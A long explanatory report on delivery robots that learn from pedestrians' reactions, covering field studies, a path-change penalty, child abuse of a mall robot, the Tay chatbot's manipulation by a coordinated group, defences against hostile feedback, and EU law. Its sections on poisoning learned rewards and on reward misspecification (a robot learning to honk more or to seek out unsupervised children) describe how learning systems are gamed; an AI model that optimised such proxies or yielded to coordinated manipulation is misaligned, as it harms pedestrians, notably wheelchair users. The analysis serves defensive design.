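Most people barely looked at the robots and quietly made room. Two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Someone else turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A few people helped, for example by stopping to press the button at a crossing. A few others interfered with the robots. One pedestrian pulled a robot's antenna, and some children blocked a robot while they inspected it.

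Pelikan and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on people helping or abusing robots and overlooked the small adjustments people make for them, which are far more common. They call these adjustments "accommodation work". Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) note in *Walking with Robots* that studies of delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea share this finding.

The adjustments can be elaborate. A restaurant worker was putting traffic cones in front of an open basement door when a robot approached. In about ten seconds, the worker pulled a trolley out of its way several times and held back the second cone until the robot had gone by. The robot only needed to detect a gap wide enough to drive through.

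A robot would be wrong to take the gap as a sign of approval. Pelikan and colleagues write that "accommodation does not imply acceptance". If 95% of people who welcome the robot step aside, and so do 95% of people who resent it, stepping aside is no evidence of what anyone thinks of the robot.

It can also be a mistake to read a reaction as hostile. A window cleaner stopped work to let a robot through, but the robot slowed down, where a person would probably have hurried past. The cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave it a little kick. A program that classified each event separately might record a courtesy followed by an assault. The robot could learn from the whole sequence to go through promptly when someone has made room.

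Even clear disapproval may come too late to be much help. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that steered around a bin into the middle of the pavement as someone approached with a buggy. The person moved towards the shop fronts, then closer still, and finally had to stop. They puffed out their cheeks in exasperation only when the robot had straightened up and was driving past. A robot that attributed this reaction to its latest action would penalise straightening up, when the problem was its earlier move into the middle. It might also miss the expression, since some of Starship's cameras film only from the knee down.

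There is no public evidence that Starship trains its robots on such reactions. The videos show what a learning robot would have to interpret, which is mostly people moving out of the way without saying anything.

### Robots that ask people to move

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts, walking alongside commercial delivery robots. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to get out of the way. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely yielded themselves. The robots honked only when a person blocked them, and not at banners, boxes, dogs or other robots.

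If a delivery robot learned from whether its path cleared, it would probably learn to honk more, because honking works and the reward would not include the annoyance it causes. Unless the robot also counted having to move as a burden on people, it would get better at making them move.

People's moods also varied with the time of day. Office workers on their way out to lunch tended to find the robots a nuisance ("It's just in the way on the sidewalk"). On the way back they were fonder of them, and some patted a robot and said, "Oh, it's here again!" This may be partly because the robots stopped and honked more often in the lunchtime crowds, but hunger and hurry probably played a part too. A robot that ignored the time of day when learning from these reactions could mistakenly attribute the pats to whichever route it usually took after lunch.

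In the busier of the two districts, many people were on their phones and didn't look down at a knee-high robot until they had nearly walked into it. Someone who never noticed a near miss would not react to it, however dangerous it was. Cheon and Shin call their findings partial, because their paper is mainly about the method of walking with robots.

### Fourteen hundred deliveries to nobody

Pittsburgh's transport department ran a trial with the start-up Kiwibot in the second half of 2021 to find out how delivery robots would fit into the city. For *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) watched the robots for 25 hours over 16 sessions and interviewed eight pedestrians. Residents placed only nine orders during the trial. Kiwibot added 1,400 simulated deliveries to create more encounters, so more than 99% of the trips had no customer.

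The team observed only simulated deliveries and mapping trips, but passers-by couldn't tell these from real deliveries. One woman watched a robot repeatedly fail to get past a vacuum hose that lay across the pavement, and said, "I bet someone is missing their delivery." People may be more patient with a robot if they think somebody is waiting for a delivery. If so, their patience depends on a belief that the operator knows to be false, and it is poor evidence that they would tolerate the robot if they knew its real purpose.

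The person who reacts to a robot may not be the person it inconveniences, as another encounter shows. A woman stopped to photograph a robot, and her two dogs began barking and lunging at it. She stepped into the road to get around the robot. A cyclist swerved to avoid her, and two people behind her had to slow down. She then told the researcher, "I'm so curious what it's delivering!" A robot that learned from her would have recorded a cheerful, interested pedestrian. The cyclist was reacting to her and might not have seen the robot.

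The trial recorded 17 incidents, including seven in which people kicked a robot and three in which they flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. One robot hit a seated café customer. The researchers themselves saw no collisions, which they attribute to quiet routes and to the robots stopping when anyone came close. Kiwibot had also found much of one neighbourhood too difficult for the robots because its pavements were cracked, blocked or missing. The recorded encounters therefore came mostly from places where it was relatively easy to make way.

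### People who leave little trace

Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw anyone using a wheelchair, cane or other mobility aid. One exception was a woman in a wheelchair who met a robot on a pedestrian crossing. She liked its face and gave it five out of five for safety, because it stopped for anything in its way and waited until the obstacle had moved.

She had room to go round the robot on a crossing, but on a narrow pavement the behaviour she praised could trap her, since she and the robot would each be waiting for the other to move. During an earlier trial in Pittsburgh, a robot blocked a kerb ramp. At public meetings about the Kiwibot trial, members of a local disability task force objected to the city's rule for electric scooters, which allowed up to an hour to move one that was blocking the pavement. An hour would also be too long for a wheelchair user to wait for a robot to be moved.

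It is unclear why the team saw so few disabled people. The routes may have suited few of them, or some may have stayed away. Reeves and colleagues point out that neither of the researchers who followed the robots in the British fieldwork has a physical disability or impaired sight or hearing, and that this affected what they noticed.

Evidence about blind pedestrians is limited and mixed. *My pavements are not for sale*, a campaign by the British pedestrian charity Living Streets, reports that four in five Britons say delivery robots could cause problems for blind and disabled people. This is a prediction by the general public, most of whom are neither blind nor disabled. TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon* reports that the makers of a popular GPS app for blind people have welcomed the robots as a "major step forward" for safety. Neither source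 gives a count of collisions or blocked paths.

People have also told Living Streets that robots would discourage them from leaving home. The robot can't record the reactions of anyone who stays at home, so their absence can look like progress. Suppose 100 people use a street every day and ten of them scowl at the robot. A month later, six of those ten have switched to another street or stopped going out. Four of the remaining 94 people still scowl, so the share has fallen from 10% to about 4%, although nobody has changed their mind. The only other sign is a 6% drop in pedestrian numbers, which a week of rain could easily hide.

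### Learning from changes of path

A robot can learn to avoid making people detour without working out what they think. In *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained a small indoor robot, built on a Roomba, to change people's movements as little as possible. Their counterfactual measure compares how people moved with how they would have moved if the robot had kept out of their way.

Nobody can observe both versions of the same walk, so the team trained a model to predict them. The model takes a person's recent path, the robot's recent path and the robot's planned movements, and predicts where the person will be at each of the next eight steps. During training, the team ran it twice for each plan, once with the robot carrying out the plan and once with the robot stopping where it was. The penalty for the plan is

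J = (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here N is the number of steps, gᵢ is the person's predicted position at step i if the robot stops to give way, and hᵢ is their predicted position if it carries out its plan. If the plan would push someone 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 metres off their path over four steps, the penalty is (0 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16)/4, or 0.09. Doubling the distances quadruples the penalty to 0.36, so large detours count disproportionately more than small ones. The full training objective also includes reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying out of people's personal space, which the team set at 45 centimetres.

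Unlike the robots in the street studies, this one learned to be unobtrusive from bystanders' reactions, though it learned from recordings and not on the spot. The team collected 75 hours of data in three university buildings, with more than 4,000 encounters between people and robots. For half of the data, they used a policy that rewarded the robot for approaching people, so that the model could learn how people swerve to avoid it. Training on that half reduced the model's prediction error by about 15% compared with training on the other half.

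The team then compared three policies in 15 runs each, and asked people to walk around near the robot:

| | Navigation policy without the two terms for people | With both terms, ordinary data | With both terms, data from seeking people out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that reached the goal | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| Collisions with people | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Collisions with objects | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Time in people's personal space | 85 seconds | 85 seconds | 58 seconds |

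Seventeen people, most of them students, also walked around the robot and rated its behaviour, without being told which policy it was using. They gave the last policy the highest scores on all four questions.

These are large improvements, but it's unclear how much the counterfactual measure contributed to them. The policy in the first column lacked both the penalty for changing people's paths and the penalty for entering their personal space, so either could explain the difference. The table doesn't include a measure of how far people actually departed from their path.

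Using people's paths avoids several of the problems with using their faces. The robot doesn't need to detect whether a smile is friendly, and people with expressive faces have no more influence than people who hide their feelings. It also includes people who aren't customers, since everyone's path counts in the same way.

However, the same change of path can burden one person more than another. A half-metre sidestep gets the same penalty whether it is trivial for the person or takes them over the edge of a kerb. When several people were present, only the nearest moving person counted in training. If the robot had made the woman with the dogs step into the road, the cyclist and the pedestrians behind her would not have counted. Hirose and colleagues list groups of pedestrians as a limitation.

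### Testing the measure on someone who cannot move aside

When a robot has stopped in front of a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement and plans to stay there, the formula gives a penalty of zero, however long she waits. The two predictions are identical because both describe a robot standing still.

Backing away would actually be worse. Suppose she would travel at one metre per second if the pavement were clear, and that the robot takes a second to get out of her way. Over four seconds, she would then be 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres along. If it stayed, she would still be at 0. The difference counts as a disturbance, even though all the robot has done is let her through. The result changes if the comparison is with a pavement that has no robot on it, where she would be 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres along:

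| Robot's plan | Penalty compared with a stationary robot | Penalty compared with no robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in front of her | 0 | 7.5 |
| Back away | 3.5 | 1 |

The penalty for entering her personal space doesn't solve the problem, because it stops applying once the robot is more than about 70 centimetres away (her 45 centimetres of personal space plus the robot's radius). Needing to reach its destination still gives the robot a reason to move, but could make it try to squeeze past her.

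This follows from the formula, not from the robot's behaviour in the tests. Hirose and colleagues mention that the robot could be compared with an absent one, but they chose a stationary one for simplicity. The choice may make little difference to someone walking down an office corridor, who can usually go round a stationary robot.

Changing the comparison would not be enough if the model failed to detect that she was stuck. A model trained mostly on people on foot might predict that she would step half a metre aside and carry on. The penalty for staying put would then be only 0.25 instead of 7.5. If anyone else was walking nearby, the training rule would also exclude her because she had stopped moving.

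Later researchers have used simulation to compare how pedestrians move with and without a robot. Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, model pedestrians as if forces were acting on them, including one from the robot, whose strength they estimate from recordings of real pedestrians. They run five scenarios with and without that force and measure how much the paths differ. They also use the simulation to train two robot policies. A method like this could detect that a robot had blocked a wheelchair user, provided that the simulation includes the kerb and the fact that she can't get down it.

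It is still hard to predict what real people would do if a robot behaved differently. For *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), researchers altered a robot's behaviour in videos and asked people to watch the edited videos. The researchers couldn't predict how the pedestrians in the videos would have responded to the change, so they left the pedestrians' movements as they were.

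### Complaints, campaigns and city rules

Some people object to delivery robots because of their effect on jobs, rather than how they drive. In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, after she stood in front of a delivery robot run by Avride and refused to move. Wilkins (2026) reports in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* that she had been blocking the robots whenever she saw them because they take work from human couriers. The public learned her reasons because she explained them to reporters. A robot that learned from the encounter might avoid her street, which would not help the couriers.

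Other problems do concern the robots' behaviour, but no single robot could fix them. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a runner who filmed a cluster of Coco's robots blocking her route. Coco apologised and said that an error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station. If each robot had learned from the runner's expression, it might have adjusted its own driving, but the fault was in how the company sent the robots out.

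Complaints can deal with such cases because people can say what they object to and address someone who can change it. In Pittsburgh, residents reported incidents through the city's emergency and non-emergency phone lines. Each robot also had a code on its lid that linked to the city's page about the trial, but people had to stand over a stationary robot to scan the code, and Weinberg and colleagues never saw anyone do so. The city held ten outreach events, yet many pedestrians still did not know what the robots were for.

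Cities don't always have the final say. Pennsylvania had legally defined delivery robots as "pedestrians", and state law there can override local rules. The national government had exempted the robots in Seoul from road traffic regulations.

The charity Living Streets says delivery robots have no national legal framework in Britain, although local authorities keep announcing new schemes. *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (Business Matters, 2026) reports that the charity wants a ban, and cites YouGov polling in support. *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026) reports that ministers let British streets become a "test ground" for robots amid lobbying by the company Starship.

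Living Streets also helps people write to their council leaders to oppose the robots. Someone who has stopped using a street can send a letter, and a poll can include people who have never met a robot. A robot's cameras miss both groups. But a thousand letters based on one template contain little evidence about how the robots behave, though each expresses a preference that a council may want to count. The charity's finding that half of Britons would keep robots off the pavement would not help an engineer decide when a robot should back up.

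Cities can also change the pavement. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring whether data and revenue from the robots could help make pavements more accessible. A wider pavement or a new kerb ramp would probably help a wheelchair user more than a small improvement in a robot's behaviour. But a city that relied on revenue from robots to pay for its pavements would have a reason to discount complaints about the robots.

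## People who try to make a robot fail: a shopping mall in Japan and the chatbot Tay

Most people on the pavements of Milton Keynes, Seoul or Pittsburgh would have misled a learning robot only by accident, for instance by reacting too late. But a few people want a robot to fail. They block its path, kick it over or, if it is a chatbot, get it to post racist remarks, often while laughing. A robot that counted laughter and attention as approval would record their reactions as some of the strongest approval it received.

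### Robovie in the mall

A team from the Japanese laboratory ATR and three universities had this problem with children in a shopping complex in Osaka. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes two papers the team presented in 2015. The researchers remotely operated a Robovie 2, a wheeled robot with a head and arms, as it patrolled the complex. When someone stood in its way, it politely asked them to step aside. If they didn't move, it went in the opposite direction.

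Groups of children without an adult blocked the robot on purpose, and some went on to hit, kick and shake it. One child called it an idiot eight times. A couple of times, a child hit its head with a bottle.

The team built a statistical model of when such abuse happens and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could leave before the abuse began. The main risk was a group of children with no adults nearby. The robot classed anyone shorter than 1.4 metres as a child. It estimated the probability of abuse from the heights of the people around it, how crowded the area was and how long the interaction had lasted. When the probability got too high, the robot headed for a taller person or a busier area, where an adult might step in.

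This reduced the abuse in the real mall. However, *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024), by Nishiwaki and two researchers from the original study, Brščić and Kanda, points out that the robot had to interrupt its task to escape. So a child who wanted to drive the robot away got their way whether it stayed or fled.

Height is also a crude stand-in for age. Someone in a wheelchair is usually below 1.4 metres too, so a pavement robot with the same rule might treat them as a likely attacker.

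Robovie's escape system used people's behaviour as evidence of danger, never as a reward. The researchers had decided in advance that kicks were bad, so the robot didn't have to learn this from people's reactions.

They also interviewed 23 children between five and nine years old who had physically abused the robot. Most had done it because they were curious about how the robot would react, or because they enjoyed it. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% of the children described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like, and that half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. The youngest children may not be able to report their own motives very reliably, but the answers count against the explanation that the children hit Robovie because they took it for an object.

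### What laughter would have taught the robot

Nobody trained Robovie on laughter or attention. If they had, much of its reward would probably have come from children who gathered round, stayed for a long time and laughed. Those are roughly the conditions in which the researchers' model predicted abuse. The robot would probably have learned the opposite of the researchers' escape strategy, steering away from adults and looking for unsupervised children.

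A penalty for kicks would help only when it outweighed the reward from laughter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot loses 5 points for a kick and gains 1 for each laugh. A kick in front of two laughing friends would score −3, but a kick in front of six would score +1. The robot would learn to avoid small groups and seek out large ones.

Abuse also gets worse in large groups. In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) followed nine children from their first approach to serious violence and divided the process into four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. In 12 hours of recordings that included 522 children, they found that a child was more likely to approach the robot if other children were there, and more likely to start mild or physical abuse if another child was already doing the same. In 40 hours of recordings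 with 363 children who had physically abused the robot, abuse was more likely to become severe when another child joined in or somebody encouraged it.

These are correlations, and some of the encouragement may have been a response to abuse that was already getting serious. Either way, cheering was a warning sign. If a robot had counted each cheer as a separate sign of approval, its confidence in its behaviour would have peaked just as the children were becoming most dangerous to it.

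The children's curiosity creates a second problem, because whatever the robot does rewards a child who blocks it to see what it does. A robot that learned to hold people's attention might learn to plead or squeal when somebody hit it, which would teach children to hit it again. Nishiwaki and colleagues note that earlier attempts to provoke pity, or to stop abuse with polite, emotional or strong words, do not seem to have worked well.

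The team instead made their own robot act angry. They gave it three styles of anger (furious, quiet and scolding), based on how ten members of their laboratory said they would behave in its place. At its angriest, the furious version turned from side to side, swung its arm and shouted lines such as "Get out of the way, now!" In a laboratory experiment with children, only the furious style reduced how often they obstructed the robot. The team intended this anger for a single child who starts to cause trouble, because abuse is hard to stop once a group has joined in.

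The robot's anger is a number between 0 and 100. It rises by 2 for every second that someone obstructs the robot and falls by 0.5 for every second that nobody does. The robot stays calm below 65, shows mild anger from 65 and shows strong anger from 95. If a child blocks a robot whose anger is at 0, it shows mild anger after 32.5 seconds and strong anger after 47.5. A robot at 100 needs 70 seconds without obstruction to calm down.

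This calculation takes into account how long someone obstructs the robot, but not why. On a narrow pavement, a robot with the same rule would start shouting at a wheelchair user after she had blocked its way for less than a minute. Nishiwaki and colleagues acknowledge that robots perhaps shouldn't express anger towards people at all.

### Tay, withdrawn within a day

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18-to-24-year-olds on social media. BBC's *Tay* reports that the company deactivated it within 24 hours. By then, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of more than one a second. Some of the tweets were racist or denied the Holocaust.

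Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Tay has since become a standard example of what happens when a system learns from the public.

It is less clear how much Tay learned, because Microsoft has not published a full account of its learning mechanism or said exactly what the vulnerability was. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, and that some of the most hateful tweets were these repetitions, which people then shared without the context. A program can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything. Other offensive tweets were Tay's own replies to questions about taboo subjects. Those could have come from its original training data, its conversations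 with users after the launch, or both.

How to prevent a repeat depends on which explanation is right. If the main problem was the repeat function, Microsoft could have just removed it. If Tay answered badly because of its original training, it needed better training or a filter on its replies. Limiting how much any one user could teach Tay would have helped only if users were changing how it responded to other people. According to the BBC, Microsoft had made clear that Tay's views came from "nurture, not nature", but the public evidence doesn't establish how much of that nurture happened on Twitter.

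Tay is still good evidence that a small, coordinated group can determine what a system does in public within hours. Cobot spent months in a chat room without a comparable disaster, partly because its users were a smaller and more settled community. Its design also helped, because users could only teach it to prefer some of its nine actions over others, while Tay could post almost any sentence. A robot that learns from strangers would be safer with a short list of permitted actions, such as how long to wait before it backs up, than with free control over its motors.

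### Kicks, graffiti and a protest

People have mistreated delivery robots in some cities. Avride's robots began carrying Uber Eats orders in Philadelphia in March 2026. Within three weeks, according to Billy Penn (2026), videos appeared of people sitting on them, covering them in graffiti and kicking one over. Fox News reported that the people who toppled the robot put it back on its wheels. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that someone wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on a robot while another person sat on it.

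Avride attributed much of this to curiosity. The company said in a statement quoted in 6abc's *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (2026) that people in a new area often "test" how a robot reacts, and usually move on within a minute or so. Its robots mostly stop and wait. Avride has an interest in making the problem sound temporary, but its account fits what the children in Osaka said. Hantula, a researcher at Temple University, took a harsher view, telling Temple Now (2026) that robot abuse mirrors human violence, with a new target.

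Few robot deliveries seem to involve an attack. According to an older figure in The Bold Italic, people reported vandalism during about 1,600 of Kiwibot's 80,000 deliveries in Berkeley, or 2%. But attackers could account for a much larger share of the feedback, because most pedestrians make way without any visible reaction, while someone who sits on a robot for a laugh may smile for several minutes.

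Some vandalism also expresses an opinion. Futurism's *Bot Bashing* describes two Starship robots in Sheffield that somebody had sprayed with the words "off our streets". Starship called it criminal damage and blamed "a few people spoiling things for everyone else". The graffiti can be both criminal damage and a sincere objection, as was probably true when the man at Astor Place pulled over a trash barrel.

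Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor who blocked Avride's robots to protest lost jobs, damaged nothing. According to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026), the police had never got involved before her arrest. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) dates the arrest to 14 October. The police charged her with disorderly conduct. Wilkins reports that she plans to contest the charge and keep blocking robots, which she considers her right under the First Amendment.

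Marvin looks much like a child playing a game or a wheelchair user with no way round to the robot's sensors, because all three stay in front of it and don't move. A robot that waits for each of them is at least safe, and nobody can teach it to do anything worse. But if it learned to discount the reactions of people who obstruct it for a long time, it would discount those of the child and the wheelchair user as well as Marvin's.

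### Means, medians and limits on influence

Statistics offers some protection against a small number of hostile teachers. Suppose a robot blocks a pavement and twelve people react. Nine passers-by dislike it and score the action −1. Three attackers want it to happen again and score it +10. (The numbers are invented.) The robot could combine the scores in several ways:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
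| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | (9 × −1 + 3 × 10) / 12 | +1.75 |
| Median, the middle score when they are in order | Both middle scores are −1 | −1 |
| Mean after limiting every score to between −1 and +1 | (9 × −1 + 3 × 1) / 12 | −0.5 |

A robot that used the plain mean would rate blocking the pavement as good. Even one attacker would be enough, since nine scores of −1 and a single +10 have a mean of +0.1. The other two methods give a negative result as long as the attackers are outnumbered.

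The first eight attackers don't change the median, but each one moves the limited mean closer to zero, which can change the robot's behaviour even while the mean is still negative. For example, if waiting in a shop doorway has an honest score of −0.7, the robot would prefer it to blocking the pavement, which scores −1 without the attackers. Once three attackers have raised the score for blocking to −0.5, the robot would prefer to block.

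These methods protect only against false feedback. Some attackers instead deceive a robot's sensors or give it false instructions. Principals may also exaggerate what they want, a problem studied in the theory of assistance games.

With ambient feedback, nobody types in a score of +10. A system like EMPATHIC chooses from a fixed set of rewards when it reads a face, so even the widest grin can't count for more than the largest of them. An attacker would do better to send a lot of ordinary signals. Suppose one child laughs twenty times, and the robot counts each laugh as +1, while nine other people each frown once, for −1. The average over all 29 signals is

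(20 × 1 + 9 × −1) / 29 = +0.38

If the robot first averages each person's signals and then averages over the ten people, the child counts only once:

(1 × 1 + 9 × −1) / 10 = −0.8

To do this, the robot has to detect that the twenty laughs came from one person. Cobot's users had names, but this robot could do that over a whole day only by recognising faces or bodies. It can't predict who will send twenty signals, so it would have to recognise everybody. The nine people who frowned would lose some privacy so that the robot could limit one child's influence.

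A simpler option is to count each encounter once, however many signals it contains. The child's twenty laughs in one encounter would then count as a single reaction, and the robot would not need to store the child's face. But if nine strangers in a lunchtime crowd all frowned at the same time, their frowns would also count as a single reaction.

### When the outliers are right

The same defences can silence people who are telling the truth. Reverse the signs in the first example. Nine people now find it mildly amusing when the robot blocks the pavement and score it +1, while three wheelchair users cannot get past and score it −10:

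| Method | Three attackers praise, nine people object | Three trapped people object, nine are amused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | +1.75 | −1.75 |
| Median | −1 | +1 |
| Limited mean | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Only the plain mean, which a single attacker could overturn, would now make the robot back up. The median and the limited mean protect the majority from an extreme minority, whether that minority is hostile or desperate.

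Limits on repeated signals have the same weakness. Say one wheelchair user frowns at the robot on twenty different days because it keeps blocking the same kerb ramp, and nine other people smile at it once each. Each frown could be an honest report of a separate problem. If a smile counts as +1 and a frown as −1, the average over all signals is −0.38, but the average per person is +0.8. A robot that followed the average per person would keep blocking the ramp.

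A designer can't tell from the scores alone whether three people who give extreme scores are attackers or victims. The designer could treat praise and complaints differently, for example by limiting positive scores to +1 and leaving negative ones alone. That gives the right sign in both columns of the table, −0.5 and −1.75. But attackers could switch to complaining. Three people who scored −10 whenever the robot drove considerately could teach it to stop doing so, even if nine others approved.

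Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Backing up because of a false complaint makes somebody's dinner late, while ignoring a true one leaves a person stuck on the pavement. For that decision it seems right to let complaints count for more, but it might not be if the robot were carrying urgent medicine.

Information about the surroundings can also help. A robot that measures the width of the pavement can tell that a wheelchair user has no way round it, whatever her expression and however many people are laughing. The same measurement might show that Marvin could step aside if she chose to. But somebody has to listen to what she says to tell her protest from a child's game.

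As with the toppled trash barrel, an employee could also look at an extreme reaction before the robot learns anything from it. Three people who seem furious outside the same shop might be playing a prank or reacting to a blocked ramp, and the employee could often tell which from a few seconds of video. But this means a stranger at the company watches footage of people who never agreed to appear in it.

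## People who never agreed to teach: consent, European law and asking openly

Someone who walks past a robot hasn't agreed to anything. The robot needs to see them to avoid running into them, but it may also record them or infer how they feel from their face or posture. If it learns from ambient feedback, it may also change its behaviour because of how they reacted.

A person can reasonably accept some of these and object to others. Hardly anyone would ask a robot not to see them. A recording can leak or be used for a new purpose years later. An inference adds a claim about the person, such as that they were angry, which may be false. Learning affects third parties, because a teenager's laugh could change how the robot later behaves toward a wheelchair user. People can also object to learning for reasons unrelated to privacy. A bicycle courier might not mind the camera but still not want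 to improve a machine that competes with him.

A robot can learn from people without recording them or inferring their feelings. It could measure a person's detour, adjust its policy and delete the measurement within a second. This would raise few problems under privacy rules, even though the person never agreed to teach the robot.

### Whether a sign is enough

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Reading a sign and walking on is not such an action, because the person was going to walk on anyway. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines on video devices that walking into a marked area does not normally count as consent to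 being filmed there.

The coffee robot's customers stepped over a taped line and then agreed on a touchscreen, and anyone who disliked the cameras could buy coffee elsewhere. People using a pavement don't have that choice. If the only way to refuse is to cross the road, a wheelchair user with no kerb ramp nearby can't refuse.

A robot does not need consent for everything it does. It has to see people to avoid them, so it cannot ask their permission first. For brief recordings kept for safety, a notice and a short deletion period may be enough. Inferring people's emotions and learning from them mostly benefits the operator, so it seems fairer to require that people actually agree to that.

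But asking for that "yes" lets people know that their reactions count. Some ambient feedback then becomes explicit feedback, which is easier to justify but no longer shows how people would have reacted without being asked.

### How the AI Act treats a robot that reads faces

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly, counting facial expressions, posture and movements as biometric data when a system infers emotions from them. A company can't avoid the definition by calling anger an "angry attitude". The definition doesn't cover merely detecting a smile, and the guidelines give the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile at the camera.

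A company probably couldn't use that exception for a robot that adds 1 to its reward for every smile but never labels anyone as happy. The reward makes sense only if a smile means that somebody is pleased, and satisfaction is on the Act's list of emotions. The guidelines also describe a system that reads players' faces and posture to find out which parts of a video game need improvement, and they classify it as emotion recognition. A robot that reads passers-by to find faults in its driving looks very similar. EMPATHIC's reaction mapping would probably fall under the definition too, even though its output is an estimated reward.

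A court could disagree with the Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Act Update* that such guidelines are not strictly binding.

The definition leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue. It would therefore cover a program that recognised that a wheelchair user was annoyed, but not one that recognised that she was in pain, although the same grimace might mean either.

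Measuring only a change of path seems to be outside the definition. The European Commission's *Biometrics* lists counting people with thermal cameras and following a suspect by clothing colour and body outline, without extracting biometric features, as examples of what is out of scope. Posture is a harder case because the models trained on the Astor Place recordings used it to predict who would interact with a trash barrel, which comes close to inferring an intention from a person's body.

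The Act's limits on emotion recognition depend on where a robot operates. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7% of turnover. A coffee robot that learned from annoyed faces in a European university hallway could well break the ban, since many of its customers would be students or staff. It is less clear whether the ban covers a pavement, which is a workplace for a street sweeper or a window cleaner but not for the teenager. A robot that films all three can't easily analyse the teenager's face and ignore the others.

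Outside those settings emotion recognition is legal, but since 2 August 2026 operators have had to tell people when they are exposed to it. The current wording in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires the information to be clear and accessible, and to reach people no later than their first exposure. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that operators can use a written notice, an icon or a spoken announcement. The notice need not state the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so an operator could label a robot as reading emotions without mentioning that it learns from them.

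Even that label might come too late. Suppose the robot can read a face from 12 metres away and a pedestrian can read the label from 3 metres. If they approach each other at a combined 3 metres per second, the robot will have been reading her face for three seconds before she can read the label. A blind pedestrian could not read it at all. A spoken announcement could reach both pedestrians in time, but repeating it for everyone who came within 12 metres would be tiresome on a busy street.

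The Act also classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings much heavier duties, including risk management, checks on training data and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product has until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also moves machinery, a category that probably includes delivery robots, towards separate safety rules. That shouldn't exempt a robot that reads emotions, because the Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk in its own right.

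A large exception covers robots already in use. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear whether a robot's continued learning from pedestrians counts as a significant design change.

### What data protection law adds

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, such as a recognisable face on video. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use it: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, or a "legitimate interest". A delivery company has a contract with its customer but not with the people on the pavement, and getting their consent is rarely practical, so it will usually have to rely on a legitimate interest.

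An operator that relies on legitimate interests under the GDPR must show that it needs the data and that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Collecting data to avoid collisions passes this test easily. Reading faces to improve the service is harder to justify, especially if the robot could learn nearly as much from how people change their path. It is harder still when some of those people are children, whom the regulation singles out for protection.

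The GDPR applies stricter rules to biometric data only when a company uses the data to identify a particular person. The European Commission notes that the AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition. Measurements of a stranger's mouth and eyebrows can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

If a robot recognised people's faces or bodies to limit how much one saboteur could teach it over a whole day, the stricter rules would apply. Its operator would need explicit consent from everyone it scanned, unless one of a few narrow exceptions applied.

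Health data gets similar protection. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't automatically health data, but the stricter rules apply if a company processes the footage to deduce information about the person's health. Those rules might apply to a robot that classified people as disabled to give their reactions more weight. The robot could avoid this by measuring the width of the pavement instead.

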